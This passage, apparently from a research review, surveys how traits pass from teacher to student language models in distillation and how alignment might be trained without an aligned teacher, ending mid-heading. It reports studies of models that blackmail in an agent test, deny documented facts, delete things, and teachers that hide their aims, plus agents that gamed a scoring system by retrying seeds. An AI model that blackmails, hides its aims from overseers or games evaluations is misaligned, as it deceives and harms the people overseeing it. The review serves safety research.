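Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without an instruction to love cats. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote number sequences, students trained on those sequences acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it from sequences written by a model that had the vector added but no instruction.

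On this account, a "cat" vector makes a model talk about cats and also has meaningless side effects, such as making certain digits more likely. A student that learns to reproduce those digits ends up with a similar vector, and so picks up the interest in cats. The side effects differ between models, which would explain why transfer between families fails. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the sixteen animals tested on Qwen, adding the vector did not make the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred to a student. However, removing the vector's effect from a trained student eliminated only somewhat more than half of the trait, so the vector explains only part of it.

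Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, emphasise the method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> and trains a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the change can take, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students at different ranks on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals.

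| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when all the model's parameters were trained. It also depended on the system prompt. These students trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, an introductory text that tells the model it is Qwen. When that text was removed during the test, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. A safety test with a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a trait that ordinary users would encounter.

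Schrodi and colleagues (2026) traced the signal in the data to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. As Amjith and colleagues describe the result, leaving these tokens out of the loss mostly prevents transfer.

These accounts are partly compatible. The student could learn a steering vector from the signal in decisive tokens, and low-rank training could make that vector easy to find. Blank and colleagues also found that a preference passed to the student only with low-rank training, although some students learned a weak version of the vector with full-parameter training.

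Accounts conflict over how general subliminal learning is. Kitkana and Arora found it in small networks without LoRA, so it can't always be an artefact of LoRA, though it may still be one in open language models. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, whose method is unpublished, so their results don't show whether the effect depends on LoRA in large models. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did. Blank and colleagues also found that the effect needs an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately, such as Adam. They report that other researchers produced it with plain gradient descent, but they could not reproduce that result.

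Findings also differ on where the signal lies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that turns traits into patterns only a copy of the same network can decode. It supports this with the finding that shuffling the numbers within an answer destroys the signal. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), replacing every number with a random draw from the teacher's distribution of first numbers preserved 40–92% of the transfer. In those small Pythia models, each number's overall frequency carried much of the trait, and the exact order mattered less.

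Any of these signals would be hard for a filter to detect. In the open-model reproduction, a simple classifier scored 0.53 at separating a biased teacher's sequences from normal ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

### When the student writes the text

A developer might try to avoid the problem by training the student on its own text and using the teacher only to score it. In Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments, training on text newly written by the student prevented teacher hacking. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same approach keeps a harmful trait from reaching the student.

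Askin and colleagues made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad answers in one narrow domain, such as medical advice. Each student started from the same aligned model as its teacher and trained on harmless prompts. A judge model then rated answers to new prompts, and the researchers counted those that were coherent but misaligned. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 6.7% before training and 83.3% for the teachers. The table gives the students' rates after training on general prompts or on mathematics problems.

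| Method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With general prompts, fine-tuning closed 66% of the gap between the student's starting rate of misalignment and the teacher's rate, on-policy distillation closed 79%, and off-policy distillation closed 85%. Off-policy distillation uses the teacher's full set of token probabilities. On-policy distillation uses only the teacher's probability for each token the student writes, but it still transferred more of the misalignment than fine-tuning did.

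For the two methods that train on the teacher's text, Askin and colleagues first used another model to filter out misaligned answers. Mildly bad advice may have slipped past the filter, which would partly explain why general prompts transferred so much more misalignment than mathematics prompts did. This explanation is weaker for on-policy distillation. In a separate run, they removed the student's misaligned answers before each update, keeping 80–85% of its answers, and the student became just as misaligned as it did without the filter. The harmful signal was in the teacher's scores, which filtering the text does not change.

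Two further experiments separated the effect of the teacher's scores from the effect of the text. In the first, a student learned the teacher's probabilities on the reference solutions to the mathematics problems, which the teacher had not written, and its misalignment rate reached 21.8%. (For the same experiment with the teacher's own solutions, Askin and colleagues report both 31.8% and 28.0%.) The second used Qwen3-14B and two models, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on summarising sports texts. With the medical model as teacher, the student's rate was 52.8% on that model's own answers and 51.7% on the sports model's. With the sports model as teacher, the rates were 16.4% on its own answers and 12.8% on the medical model's. The student's rate therefore changed by more than 35 percentage points with the choice of teacher, but by less than four with the source of the answers.

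Distillation can also reverse the damage. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three methods restored them to nearly the original model's level of alignment. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training makes these models easier to return to good behaviour than to corrupt.

### Traits that cross model families

All the students in the previous experiment started from the same model as their teacher. Developers who distil a large model into a small one usually can't do this. Findings on subliminal learning suggest that harmful traits are then less likely to reach the student, though some traits do pass between different models.

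In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a June 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda set out to trace three such traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test where a model acting as an email agent finds compromising information it could use as leverage.

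In one experiment, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet learned to follow instructions was trained on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model without the three habits of blackmail, date confusion and distress. The student did not acquire the blackmail or the date confusion when trained on the answers in Olmo's training set, which came from two other models. It acquired both when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same prompts. Students trained on answers from two further teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, showed these habits at rates that broadly followed their teachers'. Distress fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which teacher wrote the answers.

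The Google DeepMind team argue that this is not subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. The students also did not simply copy their teachers, since they doubted the date less often and blackmailed more often.

The team then tried to remove the habits by changing a small part of the data. For 540 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's answer, Olmo's answer, or both involved role-play. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect on blackmail, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's removed it. Likewise, deleting the 734 prompts with answers that mentioned a date had almost no effect on date confusion, but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed it.

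Deletion may fail because it leaves the student with no example of how to behave in such situations. The student then has to generalise from the remaining answers, which come from the same teacher and may contain milder versions of the habit. A replacement answer shows the student what to do instead. Very little data was also enough to raise the blackmail rate. It rose when the team used Gemini's answers to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused and Olmo's answers to all the others.

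In July 2026, an independent researcher repeated parts of this work with open models, choosing teachers and students from different families to make subliminal learning unlikely. Gemma-4-31B, which blackmailed in almost every run of the test, answered 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter student, blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before training on these answers and in about 26% afterwards. Qwen3.5-9B stayed at 0–1% after training on the same answers.

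Nemotron, the student that learned to blackmail, was much larger than its teacher. The small students did not learn it, and the reason is unclear. A Llama student with three billion parameters rarely blackmailed, but 47% of its test answers broke down into gibberish, so it was probably too weak to carry out the plan. The Qwen student engaged with the scenario and still didn't blackmail. Nemotron had already been through chat training and the Qwen student had not, so size was not the only difference between them.

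Smaller students did acquire other traits. When asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen massacre, a Qwen teacher actively denied about 44% of the documented facts. After training on the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, the three-billion-parameter Llama student denied more than 30% of these facts, up from about 1%. A classifier found only four answers related to China among the 20,000 training answers, and with those removed, the student still denied about 35% of the facts. Answers about politics in general may have passed on this trait, but the experiment did not test that.

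The researcher also found that supplying better answers works where deletion fails:

| Trait and change to the data | Rate in the student |
|---|---|
| Blackmail, all of the teacher's answers | 25.8% |
| Blackmail, 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Blackmail, the same prompts answered by a model that rarely blackmails | 8.7% |
| False denials, China-related answers deleted | About 35% |
| False denials, 660 China-related prompts added, answered by the censoring teacher | 48% |
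| False denials, the same 660 prompts answered by an honest model | About 5% |

The new answers used in the repairs made up only 3–4% of the data. But the repairs require the developer to know which trait to look for and which prompts bring it out, and the link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious in advance. They also require a second teacher without the trait, and the 8.7% rate after repair was still about four times the second teacher's 2%.

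For the distress habit, the researcher instead tried stricter filtering, with Gemma-3-27B as the teacher and Qwen3.5-9B as the student. After an automatic judge removed every answer that showed negative emotion, the student's average distress score was 0.68 out of ten. Combining several judges' decisions removed about twice as many answers but lowered the score only to 0.63, still higher than for a student of a calmer Llama teacher. One possible explanation was that the student had learned to identify as Gemma and was imitating descriptions of that model in its training data. After the researcher removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google, the student no longer identified as Gemma, but its distress did not decrease.

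A harmful trait also seemed to reach the student in an experiment with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands. Intelligibberish's *Your AI's Bad Habits Survive Every Safety Filter You Throw at Them* (2026) describes work by Dang and colleagues on a teacher that tended to delete things. They filtered the teacher's records by keyword, but a Qwen student trained on a Llama teacher's records still deleted things in 100% of tests. The training itself may have caused part of the increase in deletions, since the deletion rate also rose by 20 percentage points in a student whose teacher had no such habit.

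These repairs help little when developers don't know what trait to look for. For that case, Egan and colleagues propose searching for the trait in how several datasets from one teacher change a student's parameters.

### Whether distillation could remove misalignment

If harmful traits do not always pass to the student, a developer could try to use distillation to train a student without them. Ryan Greenblatt makes a cautious case for this in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025). Suppose a powerful model became misaligned because its training rewarded cheating. The developer may have needed that training anyway, because the model also learned useful skills from the tasks on which it cheated. Once the model has those skills, the developer can have it demonstrate them on a carefully chosen set of tasks, remove any examples of cheating, and train a weaker,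 trusted model on the rest. The student might learn the skills without the misalignment.

Greenblatt calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and describes several ways they could fail. Some bad examples may be too subtle to find, such as research the teacher has quietly sabotaged. The good examples may contain enough information about the teacher that the student develops a similar internal structure. It is also possible that any sufficiently capable model trained this way becomes misaligned, whatever examples it sees.

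The experiments above are most relevant to the concern about internal structure. Greenblatt's central case is to distil a model's later training back into the base model it started from, because this takes little compute and the base model is probably not misaligned. Subliminal learning also works best in this arrangement. A student from another model family would avoid most of that risk, but the Gemini and Gemma experiments suggest that some traits would still pass to it. The developer in Greenblatt's proposal would choose the tasks as well as filter the answers, which may reduce the risk, since Askin and colleagues' students acquired much less misalignment from mathematics than from general prompts.

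Westover and colleagues argue in Redwood Research's *The distillation double bind* (2026) that distilling a suspect model is useful whether or not its misalignment passes to the student. If it does, the developer may get a misaligned model that is easier to catch, and otherwise may get a capable and harmless replacement. Greenblatt suggests that the student might be easier to catch because a teacher with a hidden plan might stick to one well-chosen strategy, whereas a student that has only learned to imitate it might try several, including some that fail in ways people notice.

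A small student could easily fall between the two outcomes. It may acquire a harmful trait but show it too rarely for a test to catch. For example, a student that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has about a 74% chance of passing a test of 300 runs. Or it may seem harmless because it has not learned enough to do harm, as with the Llama student that broke down during the blackmail test, and such a student can't replace its teacher.

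A misaligned student is also imperfect evidence that its teacher is misaligned. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them safer in several languages, but the students became less safe. A reader who commented on the double bind argument asked whether an aligned teacher could produce a misaligned student by accident and was told this seemed "pretty unlikely", but the o1-mini result is a reason for caution. Before blaming the teacher for a harmful student, a developer would need to train a comparison student on a trusted teacher's answers to the same prompts.

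The teachers in these experiments showed their traits openly when tested. Both Redwood proposals mainly address a teacher that hides its aims and behaves well whenever it might be observed. Such a teacher could also deliberately choose what to put into the training data, unlike a model that simply prefers owls or tends to resort to blackmail.

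## Trials of alignment without an aligned teacher

A developer without an aligned teacher still needs a signal of which of two answers is better. That signal can come from people, a weaker model, the student itself, or written principles. Some students trained in these ways have gained as much as students of a strong teacher. But many of these trials relied on an aligned model at an earlier stage, so their results overstate what a developer could achieve without one.

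### Preferences from people

Gao and colleagues come close to comparing direct training on human judgements with distillation. On HelpSteer2, where paid annotators rated the answers, DPO without a teacher raised LLaMA-2-7B's MT-Bench score by 0.25. Their combined method closed 51% of the gap to the teacher, probably a gain of about 0.7. The teacher had learned from the same pairs, so the extra gain required more computing but no more human judgements.

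Public preference data often has a hidden teacher, a language model that wrote or rated the answers. In DPO-MIX-7K, Gao and colleagues' other dataset, language models wrote most of the answers and also ranked them. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, which is widely used in open research. A student trained with DPO on such data learns a large model's preferences. People rated the answers in HelpSteer2, but language models wrote most of them.

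Human labels are expensive, so Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested whether a small model could do most of the labelling. They trained an annotator with 125 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotator then labelled the remaining pairs, and a student with 1.3 billion parameters learned from them through DPO. Each pair had a weight of

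$$w=2\,\sigma(\Delta)-1$$

where Δ is the difference between the annotator's scores for the two answers. A narrow difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a difference of 2 gives 0.76, so the student learns mainly from pairs on which the annotator is confident.

This student did better than one trained with ordinary DPO on human labels, and the method still did better when the annotator had seen only 20% of the labels, about 34,000 pairs. Afzali and colleagues measured how often a reward model scored the trained student's answer above that of a model that had only been fine-tuned. They ran each experiment once.

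The comparison changes both who labels the pairs and how much each pair counts. Human labels include mistakes and near-ties, and the weighting reduces the influence of pairs that are hard to judge. Applying the same weights to the human labels would show how much of the gain comes from the weighting alone. Even without weights, the small model's labels matched or beat human labels on average in two of the three datasets.

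### Labels from a weaker model

In ordinary distillation, the teacher is the stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed this to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

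$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

When GPT-4 was trained on standard language tasks labelled by a GPT-2-level supervisor, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor, raised this to nearly 80%. Students did worst on the task closest to alignment, which used the training data for ChatGPT's reward models. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task, and almost never more than 20%.

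Burns and colleagues found that students' gains were limited partly because they copied their supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data ended. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the main limits are the weak model's own errors and training too long on its labels. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. This is discouraging for small students and fits the weak-to-strong bound, which guarantees a gain only where the student fails to reproduce its teacher's labels.

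Later work used smaller models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained eight-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters. They tested each reward model on new pairs from the dataset it had learned from, and on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. One Qwen student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on its own dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. A second student did worse than its supervisor on a different dataset, despite a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own. A PGR that high means the ceiling was barely above the supervisor's score, so a small improvement was more than 15 times the gap between them.

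Le and colleagues think that training on weak labels makes the student rely more on features specific to one dataset. They added a penalty for moving the student's internal activations away from the original model's. In one transfer between datasets, this raised the student's lead over its supervisor from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But a Qwen student trained with the penalty still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on one unfamiliar dataset.

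In a follow-up study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters to train a student with four billion to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents then spent five days searching for better methods and reached 0.97.

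One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, prompts the untrained student in several different wordings to choose between answers. It then estimates which of the weak supervisor's labels are likely wrong and corrects them before training. Much of the signal therefore comes from what the student already learned in pretraining. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They report that the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels, possibly because their method of eliciting those preferences was too simple.

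The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited the scoring, for instance by trying random seeds until one did well. The PGR of 0.97 therefore probably overestimates what the method would achieve on new data. However, the best method carried over to separate tests on mathematics and code, so overfitting cannot explain all of the improvement.

### The difference between two weak models

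A weak model can also supply the answers instead of the labels. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if it could write a better one itself. In a simple test, Llama-3.2-3B started with an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the student imitated them. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. The student had learned to write more headings, with no indication of how many were enough.

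Geng and colleagues' main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned but not trained on preferences. Two small models answered about 265,000 prompts, and the larger one's answer always counted as preferred. They compared the results with the original Tülu 3 recipe, in which GPT-4o ranks answers from much stronger models. The table gives the student's average score on 11 benchmarks and its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

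| Preference data | Benchmark average | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 data, ranked by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 79.1 |

The best weak pair matched the strong recipe on the benchmarks, although Qwen 3B itself averaged only 57.5. GPT-4o agreed with the "larger is better" rule on 80.5% of these pairs, and replacing the rule with GPT-4o's labels gave almost the same average, 62.9. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for question answering. Two 8B students improved when they learned to prefer a 4B model's answers to a 1.7B model's, but got worse when they imitated the 4B model's answers.

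### Why two poor answers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Each model is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. Training the student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves its arrow, on average, along

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

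where θ<sub>c</sub> is the better teacher and θ<sub>r</sub> the worse one. The better teacher lies closer to the correct arrow, so *v* always has a component pointing the right way. It may also have components that point towards errors.

Suppose the three coordinates stand for real quality, flattery and padding, and the correct arrow is (1, 0, 0). The student is at (0.8, 0.6, 0), so it is about 80% accurate but biased toward flattery. The better teacher is at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and is about 70% accurate. The worse teacher is about 60% accurate, and the result depends on what kind of mistakes it makes.

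| Worse teacher | Its main flaw | Direction *v* | Student's accuracy after a step of half *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.954, 0) | Flattery | (0.3, −0.154, 0) | 84% |
| (0.3, 0, 0.954) | Padding | (0.3, 0.8, −0.954) | 73% |

When both teachers flatter, most of the flattery cancels out, and the student ends up better than either. When only the better teacher flatters, the student learns to flatter more from the difference between them. The advantage in Gao and colleagues' method relies on a similar cancellation.

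Geng and colleagues prove that harmful cases are rare if the teachers' errors point in random directions. When the models are 80%, 70% and 60% accurate and there are more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student. But language models learn from similar text and often from each other's answers, so their errors are unlikely to be random. If a student already tends to flatter, the preferred teacher may well have the same tendency.

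The jailbreak results show how the difference can favor the less safe behavior. Qwen 3B is less resistant to jailbreaks than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1), so preferring its answers may have taught the student to be less careful. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B is more resistant than Llama 1B, and the student trained to prefer its answers also became less resistant. Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts, which all the datasets shared. In the table, the datasets that raised the benchmark average most also lowered jailbreak resistance most, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the least resistant student.

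The student's gains also grew with the difference in quality between the paired answers, but levelled off once the preferred answers scored about 0.55 points higher on a five-point scale. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B version made it worse. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because both answers were far better than the student's own, and training lowered the probability of both.

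In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a result that is harder to reconcile with this account. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems from a single smaller model. The student's accuracy rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when the preferred solution was right and the rejected one wrong. It also rose when both were wrong, and even when the pairs were reversed so that the wrong solution was preferred. Reversed pairs should have made the student worse, as they did when Geng and colleagues reversed the answers of two Llama models. Either the wrong solutions were better reasoned in some other way, or part of the gain came from DPO training itself rather than from the difference between the answers.

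### Learning the author instead of the quality

Pairs from the same two models also let the student take a shortcut. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, preferring bullet points is enough to identify the "better" answer much of the time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that the accuracy of such a rule is

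$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_f(\theta_c)-p_f(\theta_r)\rvert$$

where *p*<sub>f</sub> is how often each model uses the feature. In this example the rule is right 75% of the time, and more data from the same two models will not change that.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B on the same prompts with different sets of answers. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points when the answers came from many models and were ranked by a judge model. When they came from only two models, the score fell by 0.14 points on average. Six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from a single pair of models or got worse. During training, students learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones much more accurately when the answers came from a single pair, but this did not improve their benchmark scores.

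The shortcuts were easy to find. Qwen's preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones in about 82% of pairs, and Gemma's in 87%. Two of the OLMo pairings had almost no difference in length, but formatting still indicated which model wrote an answer. Given only features such as bold text, a classifier scored 83% at separating preferred from rejected answers to mathematics problems for one of these pairings, and 100% for another pair of models. Guessing would score 50%.

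Curci and colleagues tried to weaken these shortcuts without adding a judge by drawing answers from nine models and ranking the models by their benchmark scores. Gemma2-2B's average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, and Qwen2-1.5B's from 0.55 to 1.45. A third student improved slightly, and Mistral-7B did not improve. All four remained well below students trained on the judge-ranked data. The judge therefore probably contributed more to the gains than the variety of answers did, but it is also an aligned teacher.

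It is unclear why Geng and colleagues had so much more success with single pairs. Their method also raised a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model from 50.0 to 55.0, so the Tülu student was not a special case. Student size can't explain the difference either, since Curci and colleagues saw poor results with seven- and eight-billion-parameter students. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, which would have removed the length shortcut but not the others. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found that pairs made from two models and pairs judged by GPT improved different skills, and its developers combined the two kinds.

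Delta learning also has indirect teachers. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from answers written by people and by GPT-4o, and the small Qwen and Llama models were instruction-tuned versions that their developers had aligned. Geng and colleagues' result is good evidence that a teacher need not be stronger than its student, but it does not show that pairs from two unaligned models would work.

### The student as its own judge

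A student can supply its own preferences if it can judge answers better than it writes them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), starting with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on human-written examples. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each new prompt and scored them against a written scale. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO to produce the model for the next round.

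The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.94% after the first stage of training, 15.38% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.44% after two. The win rate was still rising when the experiment ended, but the average answer had more than doubled in length. This version of the test did not correct for length, so the longer answers may account for some of the gain.

Errors can accumulate because the same model writes and judges the answers. If it scores flattering answers higher, each round makes flattery more common, and the model that has just learned to flatter judges the next round. Nothing in the loop would reveal this. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds that the preference pairs also become less useful for DPO as the model improves, because its best and worst answers become more alike. Keeping the original model's answers as the rejected ones and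 using a later version to choose the preferred ones raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 19.69% with ordinary self-rewarding to 29.44%.

Geng and colleagues tested a simpler version of the first idea. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on its own answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7. Training it to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B model raised the average to 64.3. The student's own answers helped only when paired with worse ones, and the gain was small.

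### Self-play against a fixed dataset

Self-play fine-tuning uses a rule, rather than the student's judgement, to decide which answer is preferred. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The developer has a dataset of good answers, and the student writes its own answer to each prompt. The developer then trains the student with a loss similar to DPO's, always treating the dataset's answer as preferred and the student's as rejected. The improved student writes new answers, which become the rejected ones in the next round.

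The student was a seven-billion-parameter model based on Mistral. Its average on six benchmarks went up by less each time:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| Gain | | 2.66 | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

This levelling off follows from the method. Once the student's answers are indistinguishable from those in the dataset, the pairs contain no more information. The dataset therefore limits how good the student can get, and the method treats any bad habit in the dataset as correct. In this experiment, ChatGPT had written the dataset's answers, so the student was learning from an aligned teacher through text.

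### Self-distillation

In the simplest form of self-distillation, the student trains on its own answers without evaluating them. This can change its behaviour only if the answers are drawn from a different distribution than its usual one. Developers can change the distribution by sampling only from the most probable tokens at each position. Training on the resulting text makes the excluded tokens even rarer.

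In a small 2026 experiment, researchers used this method to repair a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had made misaligned with bad medical advice. In each of ten rounds, the model answered 1,024 prompts and then trained on its answers, which no one filtered or scored. The share of misaligned answers to a set of test questions fell from 10.2% to 5.8%. When the researchers made the harmful change five times as strong before the ten rounds, the share instead rose from 15.2% to 19.0%.

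The researchers' explanation is that self-distillation removes bad answers rare enough to be cut off and reinforces those common enough to survive. For example, a harmful continuation with a 1% chance, behind many better ones, will rarely, if ever, appear in the training text, but one with a 30% chance will appear regularly. The evidence that common bad answers are reinforced is weak, because each percentage comes from 400 answers and the rise from 15.2% to 19.0% could be chance. The model had also been aligned before the researchers damaged it, so self-distillation recovered good behaviour from earlier training that an untuned model would not have.

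The cut-off removes rare good behaviours along with rare bad ones, and rare behaviours were similarly lost in Cha and Cho's experiments. The test questions in this experiment would not have detected the loss of rare good behaviours.

### Written principles

Principles give the student an outside standard without requiring anyone to label each answer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known method. Developers give a model a harmful request, then prompt it to criticise its answer according to a principle, for example that answers should not encourage illegal acts. The model rewrites the answer to address the criticism, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and developers use its choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

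The method replaced human labels about harm but still used human labels about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues started with a model that people had already trained to be helpful, and their largest model had 52 billion parameters. They also compared rewriting an answer after a written criticism with rewriting it directly. The criticism made smaller models' answers less harmful, provided those models could follow the instructions, but made little difference for the largest models.

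*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) tested whether training on the results helps a small model. It applied the method to Llama 3-8B, with DPO in place of reinforcement learning. Harmful requests succeeded 40.8% less often, but helpfulness fell by 9.8%. The final model also showed signs of collapse, in which a model trained on its own flawed output starts to produce degraded text. The paper attributes this to the low quality of the small model's rewritten answers.

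*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested self-criticism in models with seven to nine billion parameters after removing their tendency to refuse. Llama-based models became much less harmful when they criticised their own answers, while Gemma and Qwen models improved less. These results don't establish a minimum size, but at around eight billion parameters the method already depends heavily on which model is used. A student with one billion parameters would have to recognise a problem, explain it and fix it, and failure at any of these steps would put a bad answer into the training data.

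### The routes compared

The gains below use different tests and starting points, so they indicate whether each route worked but cannot rank them.

| Route | Source of the signal | Student size | Gain | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference pairs | Annotators' ratings | 7B | 0.25 points on MT-Bench | Noisy, expensive labels; often replaced by a large model's |
| Weak model's labels | A smaller model trained on some human labels | 4B | PGR of 0.23 with earlier methods, 0.97 with the agents' best | Copied errors; poor transfer to new data |
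| Pairs from two weak models | The difference in quality between them | 1B to 8B | 6.2 benchmark points at 8B; −0.14 at 1B | Style shortcuts; lower jailbreak resistance |
| Self-rewarding | The student's own scores | 70B | Win rate from 9.94% to 20.44% | Reinforces the student's biases, including length |
| Self-play | A fixed set of good answers | 7B | 5.02 benchmark points over four rounds | Stops at the quality of the dataset |
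| Self-distillation | The student's most probable text | 14B | Misaligned answers from 10.2% to 5.8% | Can preserve common bad behaviour |
| Written principles | The student's criticism of its own answers | 8B | Harmful requests succeed 40.8% less often | Less helpful answers; signs of collapse |

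## Trials of several teachers and of repaired teachers

A developer who can't find one well-aligned teacher may still have several flawed ones. Combining them removes errors that differ from teacher to teacher but keeps the errors they share. Suppose three judges each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of pairs and exactly two are right on another 44.1%, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is also right only 70% of the time. If exactly two judges are wrong whenever any judge is, the vote is right only 55% of the time, even though each judge is still right 70% of the time.

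### How similar language models' errors are

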